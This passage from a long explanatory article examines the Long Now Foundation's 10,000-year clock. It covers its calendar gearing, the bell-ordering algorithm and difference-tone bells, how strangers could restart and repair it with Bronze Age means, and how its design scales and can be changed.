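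The calendar is harder to represent with gears than the motions of planets, because leap years follow rules with exceptions. A year divisible by 4 has an extra day, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Schwilgué used a wheel that turns once a century, with 24 teeth and a gap where the 25th should be. Each tooth sets off a leap year, and the gap skips the one at the end of the century. Another wheel, which turns once in 400 years, carries the missing tooth and slides it into the gap in years divisible by 400. This first happened in 2000.

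The Texas clock's calendar must follow the same rules for 25 of these 400-year cycles. The Gregorian year is slightly too long, so by the end the calendar will be about ten days out of step with the seasons. Hillis and colleagues considered cancelling the leap day in the years 4000, 8000 and 12000, which would have removed only three of the ten days. They were inclined to leave the calendar alone because they see it mainly as "a cultural artifact of our time".

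### Ten bells and almost ten thousand years

The idea for the bells came from Brian Eno, a British musician on the foundation's board. In the notes to *January 07003*, a 2003 album of bell studies, Eno traces it to change ringing, an English tradition in which ringers try to ring a set of bells in every possible order without repeating one. Three bells can be rung in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, four in 24, and ten in 3,628,800, which Eno noticed is close to the number of days in ten thousand years. He asked Hillis to find a sequence that would also work as a calendar, so that a listener who knew the rule could tell from the bells how many days had passed.

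Ten thousand Gregorian years contain 3,652,425 days, so the bells run out of new sequences 23,625 days early, after about 9,935 years. Tweney's article in *Wired* incorrectly gives 3.65 million tunes, which is actually the number of days, and a shortfall of about 90,000 days. Rose joked to Tweney that nobody would notice a few repeats, since the bells ring only when people are there.

Create credits Eno with developing the bell mechanism, but Rose told Heaney that Hillis designed the algorithm, and Eno's notes agree.

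### Placing the bells one at a time

Hillis's method builds each order by adding one bell at a time, starting with bell 1. Bell 2 can ring before or after it, which gives two choices. Bell 3 can then go before, between or after those two, which gives three choices. Bell 10 has ten possible places. Each combination of choices produces a different order, and together the combinations produce every possible order.

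Each bell has a counting wheel that stores its choice. The number on the wheel can be how many lower-numbered bells ring before that bell. Bell 2's wheel counts from 0 to 1, bell 3's from 0 to 2, and so on up to bell 10's, which counts from 0 to 9. Each day the wheels advance to the next combination like the digits of an odometer, except that each wheel has a different number of positions.

Hillis's explanation doesn't specify which wheel moves every day. In the examples here it is the wheel of the highest bell. This fits Eno's remark that a bell may ring last one day and first the next, which breaks a rule of traditional ringing. With three bells, the full cycle is:

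| Day | Bell 2's wheel | Bell 3's wheel | Order of ringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 2 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 3 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 1 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 1 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 3 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 2 3 |

On day 6 both wheels return to 0 and the cycle starts again.

### Day 1,000, and how to read it back

To find the order for a later day, divide the day number by 10, then divide the result by 9, then by 8, and so on. The remainders are the wheel positions. For day 1,000:

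- 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100, remainder 0, so bell 10's wheel is at 0.
- 100 ÷ 9 = 11, remainder 1, so bell 9's wheel is at 1.
- 11 ÷ 8 = 1, remainder 3, so bell 8's wheel is at 3.
- 1 ÷ 7 = 0, remainder 1, so bell 7's wheel is at 1.
- The other wheels are all at 0.

Bells 2 to 6 each ring before every lower-numbered bell, which gives 6 5 4 3 2 1. Bell 7 has one lower bell before it, so the order becomes 6 7 5 4 3 2 1. Bell 8 has three before it: 6 7 5 8 4 3 2 1. Bell 9 has one, and bell 10 has none, so the clock rings:

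10 6 9 7 5 8 4 3 2 1

A listener can reverse these steps. For each bell, count the lower-numbered bells that rang before it. Bell 7 has one (bell 6), bell 8 has three (6, 7 and 5), bell 9 has one (6), and the rest have none. Then work back up through the divisions:

1 × 8 + 3 = 11
11 × 9 + 1 = 100
100 × 10 + 0 = 1,000

The listener also has to know the date of day 0 and which bell has which number. A mistake in listening would go unnoticed, because every possible order stands for some day. Mixing up bells 1 and 2 changes the answer by 1,814,400 days, or nearly 5,000 years. Hearing the bells on two days in a row would help catch mistakes, since the second answer should be one day later than the first.

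### The wheels in the mountain

The mechanism still has to use the wheel positions to strike the bells in the right order. For this, Hillis gave each bell another wheel, which counts how many bells have rung so far that day. At each stroke, the mechanism could check bell 10 first. If the number of lower bells already rung matches the number on bell 10's wheel, bell 10 rings. If not, or if bell 10 has already rung, the mechanism checks bell 9 in the same way, and so on down to bell 1.

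This design needs two wheels for each of ten bells, or 20 in total, which is the number of Geneva wheels in the Texas clock. The Long Now Foundation's *Clock Chime Mechanism* says that the builders first tested the algorithm on small aluminum prototypes. One of these, about a tenth of full size, is now a table in the foundation's San Francisco café. Kelly writes that slots and sliding pins in the full-size wheels perform the digital calculation.

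The wheels' exact layout is unclear. Tweney reports that they have 7, 9, 10 or 12 teeth. A 12-tooth wheel can also count to two, three, four or six, and a 10-tooth wheel to five, but none of the four sizes can count to eight by itself. Tweney also says the machinists cut 120 spokes for the 20 wheels. That is only six per wheel, so either a spoke isn't the same thing as a tooth or one of the figures is wrong.

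The wheels would wear very unevenly. If bell 10's wheel moves every day, bell 7's moves about every two years, bell 5's about every 83 years, and bell 2's about every 4,970 years. Bell 2's wheel is an extreme case of a slow part that may seize before it is needed, so the ceramic bearings are more important here than almost anywhere else in the clock. Choosing a different wheel to move daily wouldn't remove the problem. If bell 2's wheel moved every day, bell 10's would move only once in nearly a thousand years.

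The bells also have to fit in the shaft, and low notes normally need very large bells. Web of Stories records Hillis's solution, which relies on how people hear pitch. If a bell sounds at 440, 660 and 880 vibrations a second, people hear these as overtones of a note at 220, because 220 divides evenly into all three. They therefore hear a note an octave below the bell's lowest frequency, although the bell doesn't produce it.

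Anton Hasell, in *Australian Bell invents the difference tone bell design for the 10,000-Year clock*, describes how he got a difference tone bell to work. The first one, cast from a computer design, did not produce the difference tone. Hasell then spent three months grinding metal off test bells and recording how each change shifted the overtones, until he could tune a new casting correctly. The finished bells weigh from 21 to 566 kilograms. A bell an octave lower is normally about eight times as heavy, so an ordinary bell with the same apparent pitch as the largest would weigh about 4.5 tonnes. The builders installed the bells in 2019 as part of a 55,000-pound mechanism, and the Long Now Foundation says they first rang in 2022.

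### Does the sequence count days or visits?

Eno's calendar works only if the wheels advance every day, even when nobody visits. Hillis describes them doing this in the album notes. Later descriptions are less clear. The foundation promises a sequence for "every day the clock is visited" on its current page, and Hasell writes that the order changes each time the bells chime.

If the wheels move only when the bells ring, the order shows how many times they have rung, and a listener can't get the date from it. But the sequence would last much longer, almost 70,000 years at one ringing a week. If the wheels advance daily and the count began with the first peal in 2022, the sequence will start repeating around the year 11957. The clock would then need a way to move the wheels through long periods without visitors, either by using a little of its stored energy each day or by having the next visitor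 wind them through the days they missed, as happens with the dials.

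## Making the clock understandable and repairable by strangers

A good way to test transparency and maintainability together is to imagine a visitor who shares no language with the builders and finds the clock stopped. This visitor has to work out what the machine does, start it, set it and repair whatever broke. The designers don't plan to have any signs. As O'Connell puts it, nobody knows what or how people will be reading in a few thousand years.

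The closest real case is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek model of the heavens from a shipwreck about 2,000 years old. In *How to build something that lasts 10,000 years*, Rose (2019) uses it to argue that mechanical objects are much easier to understand by examining them than electronic ones. The case supports this only partly. The device sat in storage for decades before X-rays showed the gears inside its corroded lumps. Researchers could then count the teeth and match them to astronomical cycles they already knew. They could also read the inscriptions on the device because scholars still know ancient Greek. Most of the gears for the planets are missing, and researchers still disagree about how that part worked.

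### Has the clock really stopped?

A working clock looks much like a stopped one because the dials stand still between visits, the bells are silent, and most of the gears turn too slowly to see. Only the pendulum shows at a glance whether the clock is running, which is a good reason to keep it in a clear case near the dials.

If the pendulum is still and the drive weight is at the bottom of its travel, the clock has run out of energy. If the weight is high up, something has jammed or broken, and the visitor can look for the fault by following the gears from the weight to the escapement. In the workshop, Tweney could turn a 700-pound gear with one finger, so a wheel that won't move even when nothing is connected to it has probably seized.

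The layout makes it easier to trace a fault one part at a time, but harder to understand the whole clock. Tweney notes that nobody can see all of the clock at once, because its parts are spread over a couple of hundred feet of shaft. Hillis compares the natural light there to moonlight, so a close inspection will need a lamp.

Winding is the step the design supports best. Alexander Rose told Heaney that the builders put the capstan in the visitor's way and assumed people will turn a handle they find. But winding may not be enough to restart the clock, since most pendulum clocks also need somebody to push the pendulum. This clock's pendulum hangs behind quartz, and the published descriptions don't explain how a visitor would reach it.

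### What the dials show after a breakdown

When a visitor turns the dial wheel, the dials move forward until they reach the time the clock has counted, which is the present if the clock is running. If the clock has stopped, the dials show when the pendulum stopped. That date is very useful, but a visitor could easily mistake it for today's.

Strangers can check the clock against the sky. Its dials show the Sun, the Moon and the stars, so if they show a full Moon on a night when the real Moon is a thin crescent, the clock's count is wrong.

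Turning the wheel can also teach a visitor to read the dials. As the days go by, the last digit of the date runs through ten symbols in a fixed order, which is enough to work out decimal numbers. Hillis and colleagues designed the dial's horizon line to move with the seasons, so that the Sun crosses it at sunrise and sunset. Over a year of winding, a visitor could see which calendar date has the longest day. This works only if the dials have far to move. If the last visitor came a week before the clock stopped, the dials will advance by only a week.

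### Finding the date from the sky

The visitor now knows when the clock stopped but not how long ago that was. The San Jose Mercury News gave the stars as the intended reference, and they do show the time of year, because the pattern overhead at midnight shifts by about one degree a day. The visitor can find the time of year more simply from the Sun, by marking the noon shadow of a post each day until it reaches its shortest, at the June solstice, and counting days from there.

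Finding the year is much harder. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis, called precession, moves the stars by one degree every 72 years relative to the equinoxes, and the clock's star display follows this movement. A visitor who can measure the difference between the display and the sky to within a degree will know how long the clock was stopped to within 72 years.

The planets can narrow this down. Jupiter moves about 30 degrees a year around the Sun, and Saturn about 12. Suppose the clock has been stopped for 300 years. The table shows how far each planet has moved beyond its last complete orbit, for the true gap and the two gaps easiest to confuse with it.

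| Years since the clock stopped | Jupiter | Saturn | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 | 114° | 65° | 48° |
| 300 | 105° | 66° | 181° |
| 359 | 95° | 67° | 314° |

Jupiter and Saturn return to nearly the same places every 59 years, so rough measurements of those two planets alone would leave three possible dates. The position of Mars would identify the correct one. The visitor would have to observe each planet when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, because it then appears in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. Mars is opposite the Sun only about every 26 months.

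This needs no equipment beyond Bronze Age tools, but it does need skill and patience. Babylonian observers recorded the appearances of Venus in the Bronze Age, and modern historians have used copies of those records to date the reign of King Ammisaduqa. Because Venus also returns to nearly the same positions, the records fit several dates, mostly 56 or 64 years apart, and historians still disagree about which is right.

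If the clock has its planned orreries, a visitor could read the planets' positions on the day of the breakdown from them and work out the planets' periods by counting gear teeth. The Texas clock may not have them, though. Hillis describes the 2005 orrery as a prototype of the clock's "annual anniversary display", but the Long Now Foundation says that Bezos's team will complete the clock with his own anniversary displays.

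### Setting the clock again

The time of day is the easiest thing to set. If a visitor starts the pendulum at noon, with the clock's count also at noon, the time will be close enough for the solar synchronizer to correct any remaining error. The synchronizer can't correct the date, though, so the visitor has to move the day count forward by the number of days the clock was stopped.

The equation-of-time cam must move forward too. After 300 years, its follower would be three-tenths of an inch too low. If the cam were also set for the wrong season, its correction could be off by up to half an hour.

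Running the whole mechanism forward would set the count and the cam together, but at one five-minute tick a second, it would take a year to make up 300 years. A practical clock needs some way to disconnect the count and move it directly. The builders must have included one, because they had to set the starting time themselves, but they haven't published how it works.

Hillis and colleagues describe only one setting for visitors, which lets future observers adjust the Moon display to match the real Moon. They hope the clock's record of these adjustments will show how the Earth's rotation has slowed over the centuries. An unrecorded stoppage would spoil the record, because a later reader couldn't tell whether an adjustment corrected for the Earth's slowing or for a bad restart.

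A visitor who can't work out the year could still set the clock to the right season and time of day and start it. The Sun dial would be correct and the stars nearly correct, but the calendar would show the wrong year. The clock would be useful again, although it would no longer meet the longevity principle.

### Is there a manual?

A good manual would make most of this detective work unnecessary. "Include the manual" has been one of the Long Now Foundation's rules from the start, and its early page lists a maintenance manual among the things the clock might display, along with weather and earthquake records. But nobody seems to have published a manual for the Texas clock. Hillis didn't mention one when he answered a question about maintenance in 2024. He said the clock was "self-documenting and functionally transparent", so that people could look at a part, see how it works and fix it.

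The foundation may still add a manual before the site opens. It says the contents of small niches off the main cavern "will be a surprise", and a niche would be a sensible place for a manual.

The builders have detailed computer models of the parts. Jascha Little, the chief clock engineer, told O'Connell that the project relied heavily on the design program Autodesk Inventor. These files could be an excellent manual for an engineer today, but they need software that may not run in 50 years. Tweney reported in 2011 that the foundation planned to let people download the clock's plans. That would at least put copies outside the mountain, where people could print them or engrave them on something durable.

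Language is the other difficulty. The foundation has worked on this separately with its Rosetta Disc, which carries parallel texts in thousands of languages on metal. *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* (Rose, 2019) describes the disc as a key to any other information that survives. A reader who knew a descendant of one of those languages could use the disc to learn English and then read an English manual. But the writing is too small to read without strong magnification, which a visitor with Bronze Age tools wouldn't have. The best manual for that visitor would be a series of pictures cut into stone or metal next to the parts they explain, showing where to push and what should move.

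### Four meanings of maintenance

How much a visitor with Bronze Age technology could repair depends on what counts as maintenance. It could mean only cleaning and winding, or it could also include adjusting parts that have drifted, replacing a broken part with a cruder one that keeps the clock going, or making a new part as good as the original. The table gives an estimate for each main component.

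| Component | Clean or wind | Adjust | Replace with a cruder part | Make an equal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless-steel gears | Yes | Little to adjust | Yes, in cast bronze | No |
| Titanium pendulum | Yes, if the case opens | Yes, with small weights | Yes, but it would keep worse time | No |
| Ceramic bearings | Partly, where people can reach them | Nothing to adjust | Yes for slow wheels, doubtful for fast ones | No |
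| Quartz lens | Yes | Perhaps, if its mount moves | Perhaps, with a bronze mirror | No |
| Sapphire window | Yes | Nothing to adjust | Partly, with small mineral panes | No |
| Equation-of-time cam | Yes | Yes, by turning it to the right season | Yes, with a flat cam | Nearly, by casting a copy |

The gears are the best candidates for cruder replacements. Bronze Age furnaces couldn't melt stainless steel, but they could melt bronze, which has a melting point several hundred degrees Celsius lower. Bronze Age founders could also cast large enough pieces. The Houmuwu ding, a Chinese ritual vessel from the late Bronze Age, weighs more than 800 kilograms, and one of the clock's thousand-pound wheels would weigh about 500 kilograms in bronze. A repairer may not need to cast a whole wheel. According to Tweney, the machinists made the Geneva wheels from separate spokes of about 75 pounds each, and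 two people could carry a spoke up the stairs.

A broken bearing could give way to a bronze sleeve with some animal fat in it. The energy lost to friction in one turn of a wheel is roughly:

E = 2π × μ × F × r

F is the wheel's weight, r is the radius of its shaft, and μ is the coefficient of friction, perhaps 0.005 for a dry ceramic bearing and 0.1 for a greased sleeve. For a thousand-pound wheel on a shaft ten centimeters thick, friction uses about 7 joules a turn with the ceramic bearing and 140 with the sleeve. The big wheels next to the drive weight may turn only once in 30 years, so the sleeve's extra loss would hardly matter there. But if a wheel that heavy turned once a day on a sleeve, it would use more than half of the 250 joules a day that the thermal winder might collect. The wheels near the escapement are lighter but turn much more often, and there is very little energy to spare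 there.

The fat would also dry out and collect dust, so someone would have to clean and regrease the sleeve every few years. People with Bronze Age technology could do this, but the clock would then need more than the "little maintenance" that the current principle allows.

The pendulum is easy to adjust because adding a small weight changes its rate. The keepers of Big Ben have long adjusted their clock by adding old pennies to its pendulum, each of which speeds up the clock by about two-fifths of a second a day. If the titanium pendulum broke, a repairer could try to copy it in bronze, but would have trouble getting the balance right. A heavy weight on a long wire would be easier to make. The wire would have to be 82 feet long for a ten-second cycle, or 46 feet for the later 7.5-second cycle. The shaft is tall enough for either if the repairer can find a clear path through the machinery.

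The cam is the only part that a Bronze Age founder could copy almost exactly, by pressing the original into clay to make a mold. Bronze shrinks by about 1.5% as it cools, so the copy would be about 0.15 inches too short. The follower moves a thousandth of an inch a year, so near the top it would be about 150 years out of place. The resulting error would be small, because the equation of time changes slowly from century to century. A repairer without the original could measure the equation of time by comparing the pendulum with the noon Sun for a year, then file a matching flat cam that would work for about a century.

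The optical parts are the hardest to replace. Small panes of mica or clear gypsum could keep rain out of the cupola, but sandstorms would soon scratch them. A concave bronze mirror could replace the lens and concentrate sunlight on the heated chamber. About 3,000 years ago, Chinese smiths were making mirrors that could light fires. If this failed, people could still watch for noon and correct the clock by hand, but the clock would then depend on them.

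### Does modern manufacturing break the principle?

The objection to the foundation's claim is that a machine so dependent on modern industry seems a poor example of Bronze Age technology. The builders shaped the steel with water jets and computer-controlled milling machines, and they bought a type of bearing that originated in aerospace engineering. O'Connell adds that they could do virtually no manufacturing at the site.

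The best reply is that the principle covers only upkeep. Modern tools can even make Bronze Age upkeep easier, because a bearing that never needs oil leaves a caretaker less to do. The wording supports this reply, since both versions say that people should be able to maintain the clock with Bronze Age technology, and neither says that they should be able to build it that way. The San Jose Mercury News went further when it wrote that the clock's creators "are using" Bronze Age technology, which wasn't true even of the first prototype.

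The rules under the principle don't fit the reply so well, because a rule about building parts makes little sense if maintenance means only cleaning and winding. The early list includes "make it easy to build spare parts", and the current one has "make it easy to build parts", which is broader if anything.

Early statements about the clock also covered replacing its parts, not just upkeep. Roberts reported in 1998 that all of the parts would be replaceable by sand casting in bronze and "perhaps some hammering". This is Roberts's summary of the plan, not a quotation from Hillis, and it was already too optimistic, because the same article describes a pendulum spring made of elinvar, a nickel-iron alloy that no Bronze Age smith could have made. But Brand made a similar claim that year, and in 2013 Rose still gave sand casting as a reason for the clock's large parts.

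Most of this evidence fits the reading that a person with Bronze Age skills should be able to keep the clock running with cruder parts, even if it then keeps worse time. By that standard, the Texas clock does well on its gears and cam, fairly well on its pendulum and slow bearings, and badly on its optics and fast bearings. The clock would pass more easily if the principle covered only upkeep, but that reading ignores the rule about building parts.

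Spare parts could close much of the gap. Hillis told Roberts that the team would leave some. Bearings would make especially good spares because ceramic keeps for a very long time in a dry place. Rose says small ceramic bearings now cost as little as $10, though the clock's larger ones must cost more. To fit a spare, repairers would have to lift a wheel off its shaft, which they could do with ropes, levers and wedges. The builders haven't said whether any spares are stored in the mountain.

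### What inspection can't reveal

According to Lemley's 2005 *Discover* article, *Time Machine*, Hillis wanted people to see how the whole clock works so that they would feel no need to open it. This should work for most of the gears, since a visitor can see which part pushes which. It works less well for sealed parts such as the air chamber, where a visitor can't see how sunlight moves the piston. The bells may be another weak point. In an early list of possible displays, Hillis rated both chimes and electronics as having "poor maintainability & transparency", but he still put chimes in the clock.

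A visitor can also see how a part moves without knowing why it has its shape. With the equation-of-time cam, for example, a visitor can watch the follower rise and fall as the cam turns, and can work out from a year of noon observations that the cam converts between clock time and sundial time. But the visitor can check only the narrow band of the cam now in use this way. The shape of the rest is based on a forecast. If the machinists had made a mistake in the part for the year 9000, a visitor today could not detect it without repeating the astronomical calculation.

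Hillis chose some of the cam's shape for its appearance rather than for astronomical reasons. He told Lemley that other configurations could have worked but "would not have looked nearly as wonderful", and he adjusted the cam until part of it resembled a woman's hips and thighs. A visitor who assumed that every curve had a technical purpose might search for one that doesn't exist. The cam has confused even people who could ask the builders. The San Jose Mercury News wrote that its purpose was to measure the precession of the equinoxes, but precession is only one of the reasons the shape changes from bottom to top.

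Mistaking a deliberate feature for wear would be worse. In the 2011 design, the cam's surface also carried a back-and-forth variation, repeated 12 times a year, that helped the clock search for the Sun. If the finished cam has these ripples, a careful repairer thousands of years from now might think they were damage and file them smooth.

Hillis doesn't want the clock to be completely understandable. He told Axel and Hillis's readers in 2019 that ordinary monuments are "very understandable", and that he wanted the clock to be something "you can never quite entirely get your mind around". This doesn't directly contradict the transparency principle, because he was talking about the experience of visiting the clock. A visitor can see how a gear works and still wonder why anybody built the machine. But the two aims compete when the designers decide how much to explain, because a sign or manual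 that helps a repairer also removes some of the mystery.

Inspection is least helpful with things that the designers left out on purpose. Hillis says caretakers don't have to worry about lubricating the clock incorrectly, because it has no lubrication. But a stranger who knows other machines may see dry bearings, conclude that the oil has dried up, and add more. The clock might run more smoothly for a while, until the oil thickened and filled with dust.

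## Improving the clock and building it at other sizes

Hillis wants people to improve the clock, and a stranger who oiled its dry bearings would be trying to do that. He wrote in 2024 that the clock may never be finished, because caretakers tend to keep changing old monuments. His example was the Sphinx, which people kept adding to for thousands of years.

### Changing one part at a time

The two rules for evolvability are to separate functions and to provide simple interfaces. An interface is the point where one unit passes something to another. In the clock, this is usually a turning shaft or a moving rod. Separating functions limits how much of the clock a change disturbs. Later builders also have less to understand when the interfaces are simple. For example, someone who wanted a different calendar would mainly need to know how far its drive shaft turns in a day.

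The designers have already redesigned the solar synchronizer several times without changing the clock's basic way of counting time, and they could shorten the pendulum's cycle by changing how many cycles make a tick.

The clock's design doesn't always follow its principles, though. One weight powers both the pendulum and the bells, so a new display that used a lot of energy could leave less in reserve for the pendulum. According to the Long Now Foundation's current page, the heated air chamber both winds the clock and signals noon. If the finished clock works that way, improving the winding could disrupt the timekeeping.

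### The Moon and the empty rooms

Visitors can correct the Moon display because it is the only display on which an unexpected change in the Earth's rotation would be easy to see. Its picture changes about every 44 hours. Hillis and colleagues put the limit of uncertainty in their prediction of the day's length at 0.86 seconds. If the day became that much longer than predicted and stayed that way, the display would be wrong by one picture after about 500 years.

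The clock's record of these corrections will measure the Earth's slowing only crudely, so it would matter most if people lost better records. A visitor who judges the Moon's phase by eye could easily be off by several hours, while an eclipse seen from Babylon in 136 BC lets astronomers work out the total slowing since then to within about a quarter of an hour. According to Tweney, Hillis has studied ancient eclipse records and the growth rings of fossil mollusks to learn how the Earth is slowing.

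The anniversary chambers leave room for much bigger additions. Bezos's website, 10,000 Year Clock, describes five room-sized chambers, for anniversaries of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. The one-year chamber was to have an orrery that ran once a year at solar noon and included the probes launched to other planets in the 20th century. Bezos planned a display for the ten-year chamber and asked the public to email ideas. He left the other three to future generations, with a mechanical connection that supplies power and a signal on the right date.

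This connection is the clearest example of a simple interface in the clock, because a builder in the year 2500 could use it without understanding the pendulum or the cams. Energy shouldn't be a problem. A display that needed ten watts for five minutes would use 3,000 joules, and a thermal winder collecting 250 joules a day could supply that in 12 days.

Testing is harder because some signals are so rare. In ten thousand years, the 1,000-year signal will come ten times and the 10,000-year signal once. People who build a display for the last chamber are unlikely to see the real signal start it, so the connection should also let people trigger the display by hand.

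Bezos's team now plans to add his own anniversary displays, but Hillis didn't say in his summer 2026 update whether the team would still leave three of the chambers empty.

### Which changes would be hard

Parts closer to the clock's time source are generally harder to change because more of the clock depends on them. The table gives an estimate for each of six changes.

| Change | What else it affects | What it would take |
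|---|---|---|
| Correct the Moon display | The planets, but too little to notice | Using the adjustment provided |
| Install a new calendar | Very little | A mechanism that fits the existing shaft |
| Correct one planet's speed | Very little | New gears for that planet |
| Change the pendulum's cycle | The number of cycles in a tick | A new pendulum and counting mechanism |
| Recut the equation-of-time cam | Every correction from the Sun | An astronomical forecast and precise machining |
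| Widen the shaft | Everything in it | Taking the clock apart |

Hillis appears to have returned from serial bit adders to gears, which made the displays harder to correct. Lemley describes the adders as programmable. In a Moon adder that turned twice a day and moved the display 16 steps a month, changing the smallest of 27 pins would shift the displayed Moon by only about 2.4 hours over ten thousand years. The same correction with gears would need at least one new wheel.

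In *10,000 Year Clock*, an interview for the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, Pritikin asked Paolo Salvagione, the project's lead engineer in 2010, whether an outsider's question had ever changed the design. Salvagione said a climatologist had recently pointed out that the cam didn't allow for water moving away from the poles as the ice melts. The builders didn't machine the full-size cam until 2018, so in 2010 they could still deal with this by changing a calculation, but now they would have to cut a new cam.

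Later generations might not need to reshape the cam. Unexpected melting would mostly put it out of step with the seasons, and somebody could fix that by turning it. Even a 37-day error would take only about a tenth of a turn to correct. The cam would need a new shape only if the Earth's orbit or tilt departed from the forecast, and astronomers can predict those much better than the length of the day.

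### Shrinking the Texas clock

Gear ratios meet the scalability principle easily because they depend only on the number of teeth, so they stay the same whether the wheels are an inch or eight feet across.

Other properties change with size at different rates. Weight grows with the cube of length because it depends on volume, while strength grows only with the square because it depends on a part's cross-sectional area. A simple pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, and so does the period of the clock's more complicated pendulum if all its dimensions change in proportion.

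Kelly puts the mechanism of the Texas clock at roughly 200 feet tall, so an exact copy at one-hundredth scale would be about two feet tall and would fit on a table.

| Feature | Changes with | Texas clock | Copy at 1/100 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a Geneva wheel | Length | 8 feet | 1 inch |
| Weight of a Geneva wheel | Cube of length | 1,000 pounds | Half a gram |
| Pendulum cycle | Square root of length | 10 seconds | 1 second |
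| Energy in the drive weight | Fourth power of length | 1 million joules | 0.01 joules |
| Yearly climb of the cam's follower | Length | 0.001 inches | 0.00001 inches |

The copy would be more than strong enough, but it would have too little energy. A mechanical wristwatch uses about three microwatts, and at that rate the drive weight would run the copy for about an hour. The cam would be only a tenth of an inch tall, and in a year its follower would climb less than the height of the bumps on an ordinary machined surface.

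The pendulum would also need changes. If each cycle took one second, the clock would have to count 300 cycles for each five-minute tick instead of 30. To keep the ten-second cycle in a pendulum less than an inch long with two equal weights, the builder would have to place its center of gravity about 0.0034 millimeters below the pivot.

A real table-top version would therefore need a much larger cam in proportion to its wheels, and a different source of power or frequent winding. The rule to make all parts similar in size should prevent the first problem, but the Texas clock doesn't follow it closely. Its Geneva wheels are more than nine times as wide as its cam is tall.

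### Enlarging the prototype

Strength becomes the problem when the clock is enlarged. The Science Museum in London expected the final clock to be an "enormously enlarged version" of the 1999 prototype. The Science Museum Group's *First prototype of the "Clock of the Long Now", 1999* gives the prototype's estimated height as 2.74 meters and its weight as 181 kilograms. An exact enlargement to 200 feet would be 22 times as tall and weigh about 2,000 tonnes. Its parts would have about 500 times the cross-section but carry 11,000 times the weight, so the stress in them would be 22 times as high.

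The builders of the Texas clock avoided this by spreading separate units up the shaft. The heaviest parts with published weights are the 55,000-pound bell mechanism and the 10,000-pound drive weight, which together weigh 65,000 pounds, or about 30 tonnes.

Greater size doesn't automatically reduce wear either. Hillis told Roberts that the designers "simply assumed the friction was going to be large", and Roberts adds that a large part can lose a millimeter or so without harm. A millimeter is 0.04% of the width of an eight-foot wheel, but 0.4% of the width of a wheel a tenth of the size. But Archard's equation for sliding wear predicts that if an exact copy of a part is ten times as large and its load grows with its weight, each turn will wear it 100 times as deeply, or ten times as deeply relative to its size. Larger parts last longer only if the designers also keep the loads down, use better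 bearings or make the parts turn less often.

### What each prototype taught

The team answered many basic questions with rough models. According to the Long Now Foundation's early progress notes, Hillis and a colleague tried several rolling mechanisms in 1997 and found that those with balls didn't work well, because the balls dropped too far where their channels met. In 1998 the team made a half-size wooden model of the first prototype to see how the face, adder and synchronizer would fit together. They also finished a Huygens pendulum they no longer expected to use, because they thought they could still learn from it.

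The 1999 prototype took three years to build. *Millennium Clock takes the long view* describes two weights sliding slowly down a double helix and a torsional pendulum of three spinning metal balls. Lemley reports that the team finished barely an hour before midnight on 31 December, too late to test the change to 2000. Lemley calls this the most complex date change since 1600. The clock chimed successfully at midnight, but this was a weaker test of the calendar than it sounds, because the leap day that made 2000 unusual among century years didn't come until the end of February.

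Gibbs saw a mock-up for the second prototype that was twice as large as the first, with seven adder rings about 75 centimeters across. The finished orrery has six adders and is about eight feet tall, close to the first prototype's height. The builders made two identical orreries, which Nathan Myhrvold paid for.

The bell prototypes tested scalability most directly, because the builders used the same algorithm in small aluminum wheels and in the full-size steel ones. A one-tenth-scale aluminum copy of a thousand-pound steel wheel would weigh only about a third of a pound, so the builders could use the small wheels to check that the bells would ring in the right order, but not to test how the full-size wheels would load their bearings.

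| Machine | Size | Mechanism | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 prototype | 8 to 9 feet tall | Torsional pendulum and adders | A mechanical binary computer can run a clock |
| 2005 orrery | About 8 feet tall | Six adders with Geneva wheels | Adders can drive a planetary display |
| Bell prototypes | About a tenth of full size | Aluminum Geneva wheels | The bell algorithm works in metal |
| Texas clock | About 200 feet of mechanism | Gravity pendulum, gears and steel Geneva wheels | The parts work together underground |

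Hillis originally thought of the Texas clock as a prototype too. He wrote in 2024 that it had been intended as a "practice clock" for a later one in Nevada. The Texas clock became the real one as the team learned how complicated it was to build underground and how good the materials had to be even for practice.

The design of the bell wheels changed least among the main parts at full size. The main dial kept most of its layout, although the 2011 plan gave the calendar year and century separate displays. The builders replaced the double-helix drive and the torsional pendulum, and probably the adders.

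Enlarging the torsional pendulum would have been awkward. Its period grows in direct proportion to its size, so at 22 times the size it would tick every 11 minutes instead of every 30 seconds, and its spring would be under 22 times the stress. The Texas clock is more a new design that uses lessons from the prototypes than an enlarged version of one, so it only partly meets the scalability principle.

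### What happened to the open plans

In 2011, the foundation planned to share the clock's designs, which Tweney described as "open source", but it doesn't seem to have done so for the Texas clock.

The publicly available plans are for the 1999 prototype. The Long Now Foundation put all the drawings and a parts list online, as a PDF and in a 1990s AutoCAD format. It also published the plans as a $19.95 paperback that includes some of Hillis's notebooks and spreadsheets. The foundation hoped that spreading the plans widely would preserve the knowledge behind the prototype and help the clock survive.

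The foundation offered even these plans for personal use only and reserved its patents, so they aren't open source in the usual sense, which would allow anyone to use, change and share them. Patents from the 1990s should have expired by now, but copyright in the drawings will last much longer.

The 2011 paper by Hillis and colleagues gives the Texas clock's gear ratios and its rules for correcting the time, but not the dimensions of its parts. An engineer could use the paper to design a clock that works in a similar way. To improve a particular part of the Texas clock, the engineer would have to get the drawings from the builders or measure the part in the mountain.

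### A second monument

In his summer 2026 update, Hillis wrote that "we have learned how to build 10,000-year clocks" and that he had begun working with the foundation to find a less remote site for the next monument-scale clock. He didn't name a site, a date or a funder.

Lack of money has held up an earlier plan to put a clock in one of the Smithsonian's Washington museums. Tweney reported in 2011 that the Smithsonian had agreed to have one once the foundation found a funder. In 2024 Hillis still said only that the Smithsonian and possible hosts in several cities were interested. He also thought the foundation's Nevada mountaintop would suit a very different clock, probably outdoors and facing the night sky.

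A city clock would need a different design too. Visitors could wind it almost every day, so it would depend much less on a thermal winder. But few buildings have room for a weight to fall 75 feet, and halving the drop would halve the stored energy. The solar synchronizer would also need a clear view of the noon Sun, which a new tower could block.

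## Protecting the clock from neglect, theft and destruction

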